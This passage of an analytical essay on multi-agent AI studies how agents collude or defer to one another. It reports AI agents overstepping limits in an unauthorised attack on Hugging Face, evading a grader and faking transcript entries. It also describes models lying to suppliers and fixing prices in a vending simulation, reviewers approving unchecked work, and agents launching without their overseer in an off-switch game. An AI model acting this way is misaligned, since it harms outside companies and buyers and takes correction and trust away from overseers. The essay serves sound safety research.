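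Anthropic's Mythos 5 has behaved similarly. Anderson notes that during the UK institute's hacking tests, copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents much as OpenAI does, but says this needs confirming. If that training explains most of the behaviour, Anderson would be less worried than if models learn to seek out other agents as a general strategy for hard tasks.

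OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the unauthorised channels between its agents to teamwork training. It lists the agents' adoption of one another's goals as a separate problem, without attributing it to that training. Anderson goes further than this in writing that OpenAI blames subagent training for its agents' deference to one another.

In OpenAI's example of deference, an agent considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoned that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead, although the other agent had no authority to approve this. Practice in obeying a lead could produce that reaction, but the first agent already had a reason to continue, and the message may only have given it an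 excuse.

The UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit Meridian Labs briefly reviewed the behaviour of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in simulated tests, looking for attempts to undermine AI safety measures. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), they found one clear and seriously concerning case, in which the model was following another AI system's instructions.

OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stick to their original job when peers try to talk them out of it. The models still have to obey a genuine lead, so they need a way to tell who has authority. Training that only makes them suspicious of every other agent could cause different problems, as Anthropic had already found.

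### Vending machines in competition

Anthropic trained Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8, in business skills and in resisting agents that try to exploit it. The effects showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, manages stock and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance, and its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can email one another.

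Anthropic found that the training had contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that Claude had lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena.

If the training rewarded profit, the lying is easy to explain. Suppose a supplier asks $2 a can, and the model falsely claims that another supplier offers $1.50. If the supplier matches the invented offer on 1,000 cans, the model saves $500. A grade based only on the bank balance would reward that lie as much as honest negotiating that saved the same amount.

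Training an agent to do well for itself doesn't make it compete in the way buyers need, because sellers that meet repeatedly, like the kettle shops, can often earn more by keeping prices high together. The cartels are the more surprising result, because an agent trained to resist other agents might be expected to compete hard.

Removing the training seems to have helped. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception or power-seeking that the company had seen in earlier Claude models. It also reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often, so Anderson is wrong to say that the whole set of behaviours disappeared.

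The more honest model also made less money. The table shows the final balances Anthropic reports for the single-seller test at two reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. The two effects may have the same cause, since a model that assumes others are lying is harder to cheat and may also be more willing to lie.

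This is better causal evidence than OpenAI has for teamwork, because the behaviour changed when Anthropic changed the training. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, since Opus 4.8 differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways too. Anthropic also named only Opus 4.7 in its explanation, although Andon Labs had seen similar misconduct from Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

### Later Claude models

The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models. NeuronFeed's summary of the results, *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten, but the other results also suggest a step back. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only model to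 start price-fixing when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also lied to suppliers about having competing quotes, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, played the Arena against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models emailed one another under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices, according to Vending Times. Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers.

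The number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm. When Sol undercut the price floor, it broke its word to the other sellers, but its customers got cheaper snacks. Breaking a promise to a supplier has no such benefit. A useful score for the Arena would count these two kinds of broken agreement separately and record how much buyers paid.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. This is consistent with the model's bad behaviour in the Arena, because the audit averages over a wide range of situations. A good average is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat rivals in a market.

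A model's resistance to manipulation may be connected to how it behaves as a seller. Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to mislead with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. Opus 5 then improved more on this than on anything else in Anthropic's tests of agent safety. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 were therefore harder to fool than Opus 4.8, and they also behaved worse as sellers. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the results don't show whether Fable 5 or Opus 5 received new business training. In May, Anthropic was working on a version of that training meant to improve business skills while keeping the model honest.

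### Credit for one agent's share

When training rewards only a team's result, an idle agent scores as well as a useful one. Developers could fix this by rewarding each agent for its own contribution. Anderson predicts that agents would then have reasons to free-ride on others' work, claim credit falsely and disguise their own work so that nobody else could take credit for it, but cites no experiment that tests this.

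Suppose a grader splits 10 points between two agents according to how much work it thinks each did. If both did half, each gets 5. An agent that convinces the grader it did 70% gets 7, although the work is no better. An honest agent can also lose points by helping. Suppose it knows about a bug, and telling the other agent would raise the total from 10 points to 12 but cut its own share from 50% to 40%. Its score would fall from 5 to 4.8, so it scores higher by keeping quiet.

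Psarou and colleagues' method for automated cars, which compares the results with and without each car, would avoid both problems. If a developer used it on the two agents, boasting would add nothing to an agent's score, and sharing the bug would raise the first agent's score by the full 2 points. But the method needs an extra run for every agent, and it undervalues agents that duplicate one another's work. If two agents find the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit.

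Anderson also doubts that adding a language model to watch for bad behaviour would solve the problem. As long as the behaviour earns a high score, training pushes agents to hide it better. Agents would find it harder to get around a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

### Reviewers that stop checking

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method around such a check. It uses a game, designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents review each other's work over ten rounds. In each round, both agents do their own task, such as analysing code or searching for data, then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

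An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of the other agent's actions. In the main version, the logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000 characters. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to reject every time.

After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and each writes itself a private note. Because the other agent's work is right about 87% of the time, an agent that follows the rule usually learns that it was wrong. By the fourth round, one agent had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and it began to accept the other agent's work.

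This happened with nearly all of the ten models in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Agents started accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs, though never in the first round. With Qwen3.6, an open model, 98 of 100 agents wrote a note loosening the rule before they first broke it, as did all 100 agents with Claude Opus 4.6.

Greater skill at the tasks did not stop agents from accepting unchecked work. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues set aside for testing, Opus 4.6 solved the largest share, but both of its agents accepted unchecked work in 82% of rounds, compared with 14% for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model.

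### Why the penalty must keep growing

Training on the game's feedback would strengthen the habit of accepting work without the log. Let *p* be the chance that the other agent's work is right. A correct verdict earns 10 points, so an agent without the log earns an average of 10*p* by accepting and 10(1 − *p*) by rejecting. When *p* is 0.87, accepting breaks the rule but earns an average of 8.7 points, compared with 1.3 for rejecting.

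A developer might add a penalty, λ, for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. To keep the numbers simple, suppose accepting scores 1 if the work is right and −(1 + λ) if it is wrong, while rejecting scores −1 if the work is right and 1 if it is wrong. The average scores are then

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

reject: −*p* + (1 − *p*)

Rejecting scores higher only when

λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

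| Share of work that is right | Penalty needed before rejecting scores higher |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

As agents get better at their tasks, a reviewer that approves everything makes fewer mistakes, so the penalty for each mistake has to be larger to discourage blanket approval. A penalty that works for one model can therefore be too small for a more capable one. But an enormous penalty from the start would make training erratic, because a few rare disasters would dominate the scores.

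The threshold is high partly because this scheme also punishes an agent for rejecting good work. If rejecting always scored 0, the threshold would be half as high, at (2*p* − 1)/(1 − *p*), but it would still grow without limit as *p* approaches 1.

### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues instead score a verdict by the evidence behind it.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work is right | +1 | −1 |
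| Complete log arrived, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores one point more than accepting, however good the other agent is. Rejecting everything is still not the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns 1 instead of 0. A simple program checks whether the log arrived by comparing the messages with the original, so no language model has to judge this.

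The method also scores the steps that lead to a verdict. A private note gets the score of the agent's next verdict, which discourages notes that lead the agent to abandon the rule. A message gets the average of both agents' verdict scores, since it can help either of them check the other's work.

Each agent also gets a separate score for solving its own task, because training a model only as a reviewer can make it worse at solving tasks. After four of the twelve training steps, a version without this score solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

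Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-round games and then tested it in ten-round games. The agents kept their memories and still received the misleading feedback. The table shows the version in which logs can't get through, except for the last row, which covers both versions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both agents accept | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Individual verdicts that accept | 72.5% | 5.5% |
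| Notes that loosen the rule after a rejection the game marked wrong | 78% | 32% |
| Such notes followed by an acceptance in the next round | 72% | 9% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

Because the trained agents rejected more work, they were told more than three times as often as the untrained agents that they had wrongly rejected good work. In one example from Luo and colleagues, a trained agent responded by planning to ask for the log in pieces. The effect of the training also persisted when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. Both trained agents accepted in at most 1.7% of those rounds, while both untrained agents accepted in at least 40%.

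When the message limit did allow complete logs, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time after receiving one, about as often as before training, so they hadn't simply learned to reject everything. But in a third of their verdicts, they still accepted work without a complete log, down from 47.5%. This is partly because the check is strict. In nearly two thirds of these cases, the log had arrived in a slightly different format or was at least 90% complete.

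Luo and colleagues call the original behaviour collusion, but one of their own tests suggests that the agents were only acting alike. When they paired an untrained agent with a trained one that almost always rejected, the untrained agent accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the agent's approvals didn't depend on getting approval in return. The reviews are equally unreliable either way, but the result leaves open whether this training would stop two agents that had agreed to approve each other's work.

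The method also has a narrow range of uses. It needs a rule stating what evidence a decision requires and a check that the agents can't tamper with. It would suit a rule that code must pass its tests before anyone approves it, but not a decision about whether a business plan is sensible, because assessing that evidence takes judgement. OpenAI's agents put false entries in their own transcripts, so a real system would have to record the evidence somewhere the agents can't edit. Luo and colleagues suggest digitally signed records. Their experiments also covered only one trained model, in one game, with two agents at a time.

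### Whether teamwork spreads

The most direct way to find out whether teamwork training encourages collusion would be to train a model to cooperate, then test whether it colludes as a rival seller or a reviewer. None of the studies in Luo and colleagues' survey of related work does both, judging by the survey's descriptions. The studies that train agents to work together measure task performance. The collusion studies mostly measure collusion, try to detect it or change the incentives, without first training the models to cooperate better.

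Luo and colleagues' survey describes one related study, Cahyono (2026), which found that agents that had slipped into approving unchecked work kept doing so after the incentive was gone and they had new partners. The agents picked up this habit during the game rather than in training, so the result doesn't show what training would do, but it does show that a cooperative habit can outlast the conditions that produced it.

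A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same jobs, one in a team and rewarded for the team's result, the other alone. Researchers could then put each model with copies of itself in the kettle market and the reviewing game, and compare the prices in the first and the approvals in the second. They would also need to test how the sellers respond to a price cut, to tell coordination from poor learning. The copy trained alone is essential because any extra training could make a model a better seller, and better sellers may charge more without having learned anything about teamwork.

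## Whether one training target can serve both kinds of case

Companies use the same general-purpose model to book tables, set prices and review code, and one agent may do all three in a day. This makes it hard to avoid the problem by training one model to cooperate and another to compete. Anderson says a model used this way should work well with other agents without secretly colluding, and resist exploitation without starting turf wars. Training would have to reward something that produces all of these behaviors.

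### The cases side by side

The table sorts the main cases by who loses, what depends on the agents being independent, and whether anyone in charge has allowed them to coordinate.

| Case | Who loses, and when | What would be lost if the agents acted as one | Permission to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at a junction | Other road users, when the cars fail to coordinate | Nothing | Yes, the law requires it |
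| A fleet choosing routes | Other drivers, when the fleet saves time at their expense | Nothing, if it counts everyone's time | No rule either way |
| Catching fish | The fishers and later buyers, when the fishers take too much | Nothing, if somebody else fixes the total catch | Yes for the whiting companies, within limits |
| Queueing for jobs | Everyone in the queue, when the agents flood it | Nothing | No rule either way |
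| Three orders for one backend | All three users when the agents fight, and two of them when the agents bargain | Nothing | None for choosing the language |
| Setting prices | Buyers, when the sellers coordinate | Low prices | None, though silent matching is usually legal |
| Financial trading | Investors, when traders collude or when buyers stay away in a crash | Prices based on separate judgements | Only through the exchange's pauses |
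| OpenAI's hacking test | Hugging Face and the testers, when the agents coordinate | Scores that measure one agent | None |

Asking what would be lost if the agents acted as a single agent separates the two kinds of case better than asking who loses. People other than the agents can lose in both, as other road users do when cars fail to coordinate and buyers do when sellers succeed in coordinating.

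Some agents need both kinds of behaviour in the same job. The whiting companies were allowed to divide their quota but not to discuss sales. Traders benefit from returning to the market together after a pause, but each should choose its own price. So a developer can't simply train a model to coordinate on roads and compete in markets.

### The same skills save a fishery and fix a price

An agent that preserves a fishery holds back when it could take more, watches what the others take, and responds when somebody cheats. A seller in a cartel does the same with prices. Idowu and colleagues write that stable collusion needs a way to detect cheating and a credible way to punish it. The whiting cooperative also needed both, which is why it had the power to expel a member that broke the rules.

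The two cases even require about the same patience. Suppose five agents fish the lake that refills to 100 tonnes each month. Each can catch 10 tonnes a month forever. An agent that cheats can take everything the other four leave, which is 60 tonnes, but the lake is then empty for good. If δ is the weight an agent puts on next month's catch compared with this month's, holding back is worth 10/(1 − δ) tonnes. It pays when

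10/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, or δ ≥ 5/6.

For *n* shops selling identical kettles, the high price holds when δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which for six shops is also 5/6. An agent just patient enough to preserve this lake is therefore patient enough to keep up a cartel of six shops.

Training agents to be impatient or to disregard one another would weaken cartels, but it would also lead agents to overfish shared lakes. Developers have to preserve agents' ability to coordinate and influence when they use it.

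### What the target has to mention

Suppose training rewards some combination of the agents' own payoffs, such as their total or the lowest of them. In the two-agent game, the friends' assistants and the village shops have the same payoffs, so any such combination gives the same reward for matching on a day for dinner as for matching on a day to raise prices. To reward only the dinner match, the target has to include something outside the group, either what happens to outsiders or who has permission to coordinate.

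The agents must also be able to tell which game they are in. Suppose they can't, each game comes up half the time, and the developer rewards the total for everyone, including customers. Matching adds 8 to the total when it arranges a dinner and subtracts 2 when it raises prices, so on average it adds 3. Training would still teach the agents to match every time, even when that raises prices for customers.

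Language models can usually identify which kind of case they are in, because prompts contain clues such as references to wholesale costs and competitors. In the first round, one of Anthropic's simulated sellers wrote about avoiding a price war. It had identified the kind of case, but its goal was profit, which gave it no reason to use that information to help buyers. A trading program that receives only prices and quantities has less information for telling the cases apart.

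### How sure an agent should be

An agent will often have to act without knowing whether anyone wants it to coordinate. Let *p* be the chance that coordination is wanted, *B* the benefit if it is, and *H* the harm if it isn't. If doing nothing counts as zero, the agent should coordinate when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

The table shows what this requires when the benefit is 8, as it was for the dinner.

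| Harm if unwanted | Chance that coordination is wanted must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 80 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

With a harm of 2, as in the price game, an agent can coordinate even if it thinks coordination is probably unwanted, because the harm is small and the benefit is larger. With a harm of 800, it needs to be nearly certain that coordination is wanted. The benefit includes any damage that coordination prevents, so the same rule can favour quick action. If two cars can save a patient's life by clearing a lane, the benefit might be 800 and the harm of moving unnecessarily 2. A 0.3% chance that the move is needed is then enough to justify it.

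The rule is hardest to use when the stakes are highest. With a harm of 800, an agent that is 99.5% sure should go ahead and one that is 98% sure should not. It would be rash to rely on an agent to know its confidence that precisely, especially when it stands to gain from deciding to go ahead. Agents on OpenAI's message board treated others' participation in the attack as a reason to join, although that participation was no evidence of what OpenAI or Hugging Face wanted. Copies of one model also tend to misjudge *p* in the same direction, so many of them can make the same mistake at once.

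Asking a person is often better than estimating. Suppose there is a 90% chance that coordination would be welcome, with a benefit of 8 if it is and a harm of 80 if it isn't. Going ahead on that estimate is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 80, or −0.8, so the agent should hold back. If it can get a reliable answer by asking, and asking reduces the value by 1, then asking is worth 0.9 × 8 − 1, or 6.2. That reduction grows when many agents ask at once, as it did for Waymo's cars. A confident answer from another agent can't replace one from whoever is in charge.

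### Cooperative agents on every side

Cooperativeness is one candidate for a single training target. Dafoe and colleagues hope that widely shared improvements in cooperative skill do more good than harm. If so, developers could reward agents for finding joint gains with whomever they meet. Such training would suit the lake, the job queue and the shared backend, where agents that talked first would have had less reason to write malware.

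The agents in the attack on Hugging Face shared discoveries freely and sometimes gave up their own runs for the group, so they would score very well on most measures of cooperativeness. Training for cooperativeness alone would reward much of what made the group dangerous.

Defenders can reply that they hoped cooperative skills would be widely shared, so outsiders would have cooperative agents too. This reply has some force in markets, where cooperation among buyers can stop sellers from colluding. Suppose the agents of kettle buyers pool ten weeks of purchases into one order, and two shops each put a weight of 0.9 on next week's profit relative to this week's. A shop that undercuts now wins ten weeks of sales at once, and its rival can't respond until the next order. Each shop's weight on that next order is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 0.35. The two shops would need a weight of at least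 one half to keep the price up.

But this works only for outsiders who know they are affected, can find one another and have something to bargain with. Kettle buyers might meet these conditions, but Hugging Face did not know the agents existed until they were attacking it, and a pedestrian can't negotiate with every passing fleet.

### Counting everyone's welfare

A developer could instead reward agents for their total effect on everybody, including people outside the group. In theory this is close to ideal on roads, because drivers who counted the delay they caused others would use the shortcut in Braess's example just enough. An agent that counted Hugging Face's losses would also have had a reason to stay out.

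The same target may not stop a cartel. When the two kettle shops raise their price from $20 to $30, all 100 customers still buy. The shops gain $1,000 a week and the customers lose $1,000. Everyone's total money doesn't change, so an agent trained to maximize that total has no reason to keep the price at $20.

Suppose, more realistically, that 20 of the customers would pay no more than $25. At $30 they go without a kettle, and each loses the $5 benefit of buying one at $20. The total now falls by $100. The other 80 customers pay $800 more, but this doesn't change the total, because the shops receive the money. The target therefore doesn't count most of what buyers resent about price-fixing unless the developer gives their losses more weight than the shops' gains, which requires somebody to choose the weight.

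Agents also struggle to learn from an outcome they barely influence. In Akman and colleagues' study, automated cars made traffic worse when they were rewarded for keeping everyone's average trip short. Psarou and colleagues' remedy is to compare results with and without each car. That works in a simulation, but nobody can rerun a real market without one of its sellers.

Another objection is that an agent with this target would have to decide for itself what is good for people. In its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI warns against models deciding for themselves what a person truly wants or which future a society ought to have, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The agents that held a contest to choose the programming language had arguably made that kind of decision for two of their three users. In a hacking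 test, a welfare-minded agent might even conclude that cheating hurts nobody, because the damage from a meaningless score comes later and falls on people it never meets.

Those who favour the welfare target can answer that an agent could use its judgements about welfare only to choose among actions it already has permission to take. A fleet could then pick the routes that delay other drivers least, and a seller could decline to raise prices, but neither could break a rule for the general good. This answers the worry about agents overruling people, but it makes good behaviour depend heavily on what agents are permitted to do, as well as on the training target.

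### Loyal agents that may not collude

Training an agent for loyalty leaves most of the weighing to people. The agent does what its principals want, and a separate rule forbids it to collude. OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to this kind of loyalty, without the separate rule. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI asks models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

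Several of the Spec's rules apply directly to groups of agents. As Mowshowitz describes them, a model must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to someone else. It must support correction and shutdown, and flag evidence that oversight has failed. It must also "treat the side effects of its actions as real" unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that followed these rules during OpenAI's hacking test would have treated Hugging Face as a real company with real systems, and would have looked for a way to report the message board.

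Loyalty helps buyers less, because the shop owner is the agent's principal and wants high prices. The Spec has a top level of rules that users can't override, and Mowshowitz notes that the new version of this level puts more emphasis on violations of the law. That should rule out an illegal agreement on minimum prices, but it doesn't obviously rule out silently matching a rival's price, which is usually legal. Under the Spec, models should also control the side effects of their work, but OpenAI has moved this rule to the level that users can override. Even if higher prices count as a side effect, a shop owner could tell the agent to ignore them.

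The separate ban would therefore have to protect the buyers, and it needs a definition of collusion that covers conduct without messages. The agent could ask whether it would make the same choice if its rivals couldn't see it. A kettle shop would cut its price if its rival couldn't see the cut, so a shop that keeps its price up only because the rival is watching fails the test, while one that lowers its price to keep its customers passes. Dou and colleagues did something similar when they hid the previous price from their trading programs, and the extra profit disappeared. The test makes sense only where people need the agents to be independent, because a fishing agent that limits its catch expecting others to do the same would also fail.

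An agent may also have several principals who disagree. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, the operator and the end user, and notes that deciding whose interests come first is a governance question as well as a technical one. It also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. The agent that went ahead when another agent posted "GO" was submissive in this sense. Loyalty training has to make agents corrigible without making them submissive, which the paper calls an unsolved problem.

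Writing such rules down doesn't ensure that a model follows them. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's counterpart, the Claude Constitution, relies more on character and virtue than on rules. Rules are easier to check, but good character might help in situations that no rule covers. Still, many of the agents on the message board recognised that the attack was wrong and found an excuse to continue, so character may need the support of rules.

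### Following the norms of each setting

People cooperate at home and compete at work without a separate upbringing for each, because they learn the norms of each setting. A driver gives way to an ambulance, a student doesn't pass answers to a friend, and a shopkeeper doesn't call a rival to discuss prices. An agent trained with the single target of following the norms of whatever setting it is in could coordinate with other agents on a road but not in a market. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Newsroom America reports that the value of care in OpenAI's Spec includes "following relevant social and professional norms".

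Norms are attractive because they carry information that an agent's own payoffs lack. The shopkeeper doesn't have to calculate what a cartel costs buyers, since competition law and ordinary business practice already reflect it. Language models' training data also includes a great deal about these norms, so the models start with most of the knowledge they need.

But many norms depend on people being slow and forgetful. Few restaurants forbid diners from reserving several tables and cancelling the extras, because hardly anyone has time to do it across a whole town, but an AI assistant does. Anthropic similarly points out that people hold meetings before starting work partly because mistakes waste time and money, whereas acting on information takes an agent about as little effort as passing it on. Agents can also be copied, which no human norm had to allow for.

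Agents can also develop their own norms. Some agents on OpenAI's message board carefully followed the group's rules on file ownership and vetoes while attacking another company. An agent trained to fit in with those around it might have done the same.

The natural reply is that the norms should come from the people responsible for the setting. That excludes the message board's rules and those of a trade association that considers price-fixing acceptable. These people have made their wishes clear for a long-established setting such as an exam, but they may not have thought about a job queue that no one has written rules for. In that case, the agent has to ask or fall back on the decision rule.

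### Changing the rules instead of the agents

To prevent cartels, societies fine the members, reward informers and design auctions that are hard to rig, rather than relying on good character. Idowu and colleagues sort these measures into five groups (sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring, market design, and governance) and look for an equivalent of each for AI agents. If those equivalents work, developers could leave the training target unchanged and make collusion unprofitable by changing the agents' environment.

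Leniency turns the members of a cartel against one another, because a company that suspects its partners of planning to confess has a strong reason to confess first. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. One member, MAN, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing programs that Banerjee proposed in 2023. Suppose the two kettle shops sell through an online platform and each makes $500 a week at $30. The platform promises that if one shop cuts its price first and the other retaliates with its own cut, it will top up the first shop's income to $500 a week. A shop that cuts to $29.99 then makes $999 in the first week and at least $500 a week afterwards, so cutting now is better than waiting, however patient the shop is. Since the other shop can work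 this out too, both cut at once, and the platform never has to pay.

Other measures make cheating on a cartel harder to detect. Sealed bids let a member undercut the rest and win the contract before they find out, whereas in an open auction they would see the lower bid at once. Online platforms could also hide cheating by delaying information about rivals' prices or reporting only averages.

The same change would do damage on a lake, where fishing agents need to see one another's catches to know whether the agreement is holding. Hiding the catches would make cheating safer. An institution's designer therefore has to sort the cases just as the agents do. But a competition authority has more information than a single seller, can consult the people affected, and can correct the rules later without retraining any model.

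Agents can also get around institutions in ways that people cannot. A company can replace a banned agent with a slightly altered copy under a new name, which weakens any penalty based on past behaviour. Agents might take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect the rewards for reporting. The remedies can also work against each other. Giving agents changing pseudonyms would make it harder for partners in a cartel to recognise one another, but it would also stop honest agents from building a reputation. Overly broad penalties could make agents avoid useful teamwork altogether.

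Institutions also need somebody to set them up. OpenAI's agents met on a board that no one had designed, and they spent much of their effort getting around a grader they expected to catch them. Better rules would have put more obstacles in their way without giving them a reason to respect the rules. Even this approach therefore depends on training agents not to tamper with the rules or the people who enforce them. Some of the measures also change the training target itself. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chica and others in which learning programs lost reward for pricing above the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

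None of the five approaches covers every case alone. The most promising target combines parts of several. It would train the agent to do its principal's work, coordinate with other agents where the people responsible for the setting allow it, ask when they haven't said and the harm could be serious, and never interfere with oversight. The agent would behave differently on a road than in a market because the permissions differ. Concern for outsiders would still guide its choices within these limits. This target is untested, and it depends on the agent knowing whose permission to accept.

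### Whom to believe

Claims about permission often reach an agent through other agents. Anthropic tested how well its models judge such sources. In one experiment, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but the agent received no warning that any scout might be unreliable.

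Newer models caught more of the lies. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies, one that averaged every report and one that ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it.

The second strategy would fail badly in the company's group-decision experiment, where an agent that contradicts the others may be the only one with the fact that matters. Training an agent to be more suspicious of a lone dissenter would help it with the lying scout but hurt it in the group, and training it to be more trusting would do the reverse.

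Anthropic concludes that no single setting of trust can fix both faults. It inferred this from the two experiments and did not test it by training a model to be more or less trusting. Its results show that the trade-off isn't fixed, because Mythos 5 did well on both tests. A model that is better at working out who could know what can improve on both. But if a model's judgment stays the same, training that only rewards suspicion or deference probably reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

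Similarly, if training makes an agent dismiss whatever its peers tell it, the agent won't take a false "GO" as permission, but it may also ignore a peer's warning to stop. Anderson worries that an agent made resistant to manipulation by other agents may also hold more tightly to its current goal and become harder for people to correct.

People rarely solve this by choosing how trusting to be in general. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and that people who lie risk their reputations. Agents mostly have no equivalent. A simple one for permission would be a message that only the responsible person's account can send, so an agent wouldn't have to guess from the tone of "GO" whether the sender has authority. That doesn't help when facts are scattered among honest colleagues, because the agent still has to weigh the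 evidence itself.

### Correctable agents in uncorrectable groups

Developers usually train and test one agent at a time, but a group of well-behaved agents can still do harm. Anderson gives the example of GTG-1002, a hacking group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless, which other Claude agents carried out. An agent that saw only its own task had little reason to refuse.

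Oversight can fail in a similar way. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study agents that can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or drop their plan. They call an agent corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as either of the other options. An agent that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to wait, because the person can stop a bad one. But the person sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough prefers to decide for itself.

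With bell-shaped uncertainty, the dividing line is simple. Let *μ* be the profit the agent expects, *σ* the spread of its uncertainty, and *β* a measure of how erratic the person is. The agent waits when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

If *σ* and *β* are both 1, it waits as long as it expects a profit or loss of no more than 0.5.

Now suppose a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by an agent, and one marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects that, if only one campaign runs, its own would make 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. Both amounts are within the limit, so each agent would wait if the other had dropped its campaign. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%. The table shows what the first agent expects the firm to earn.

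| First agent's choice | Second launches | Second waits | Second drops its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Drop the campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent prefers to wait only if the second has dropped out. Otherwise it launches to avoid the risk that the manager will run only the other campaign, which it thinks is bad. Once the first agent launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both agents unselfishly want the firm to make money, yet they bypass the manager, and each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

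The problem disappears if the effects of the agents' actions simply add up. The other agent's action then changes the total but not the advantage of waiting, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together. Even a small interaction between the effects can break this result. Suppose each agent expects 0.4 from its own campaign, and running both brings in an extra 0.15 because customers remember the brand better. If one launches, the other expects its own launch to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it launches without asking.

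A manager who always chose the most profitable option would also solve the problem, because the agents would lose nothing by waiting. But real managers make mistakes, and agents that expect to be right more often than their overseers have more reason to go around them. A target that rewards only good results for the firm would therefore not keep agents under oversight, because they need some reason to wait even when they think they know better.

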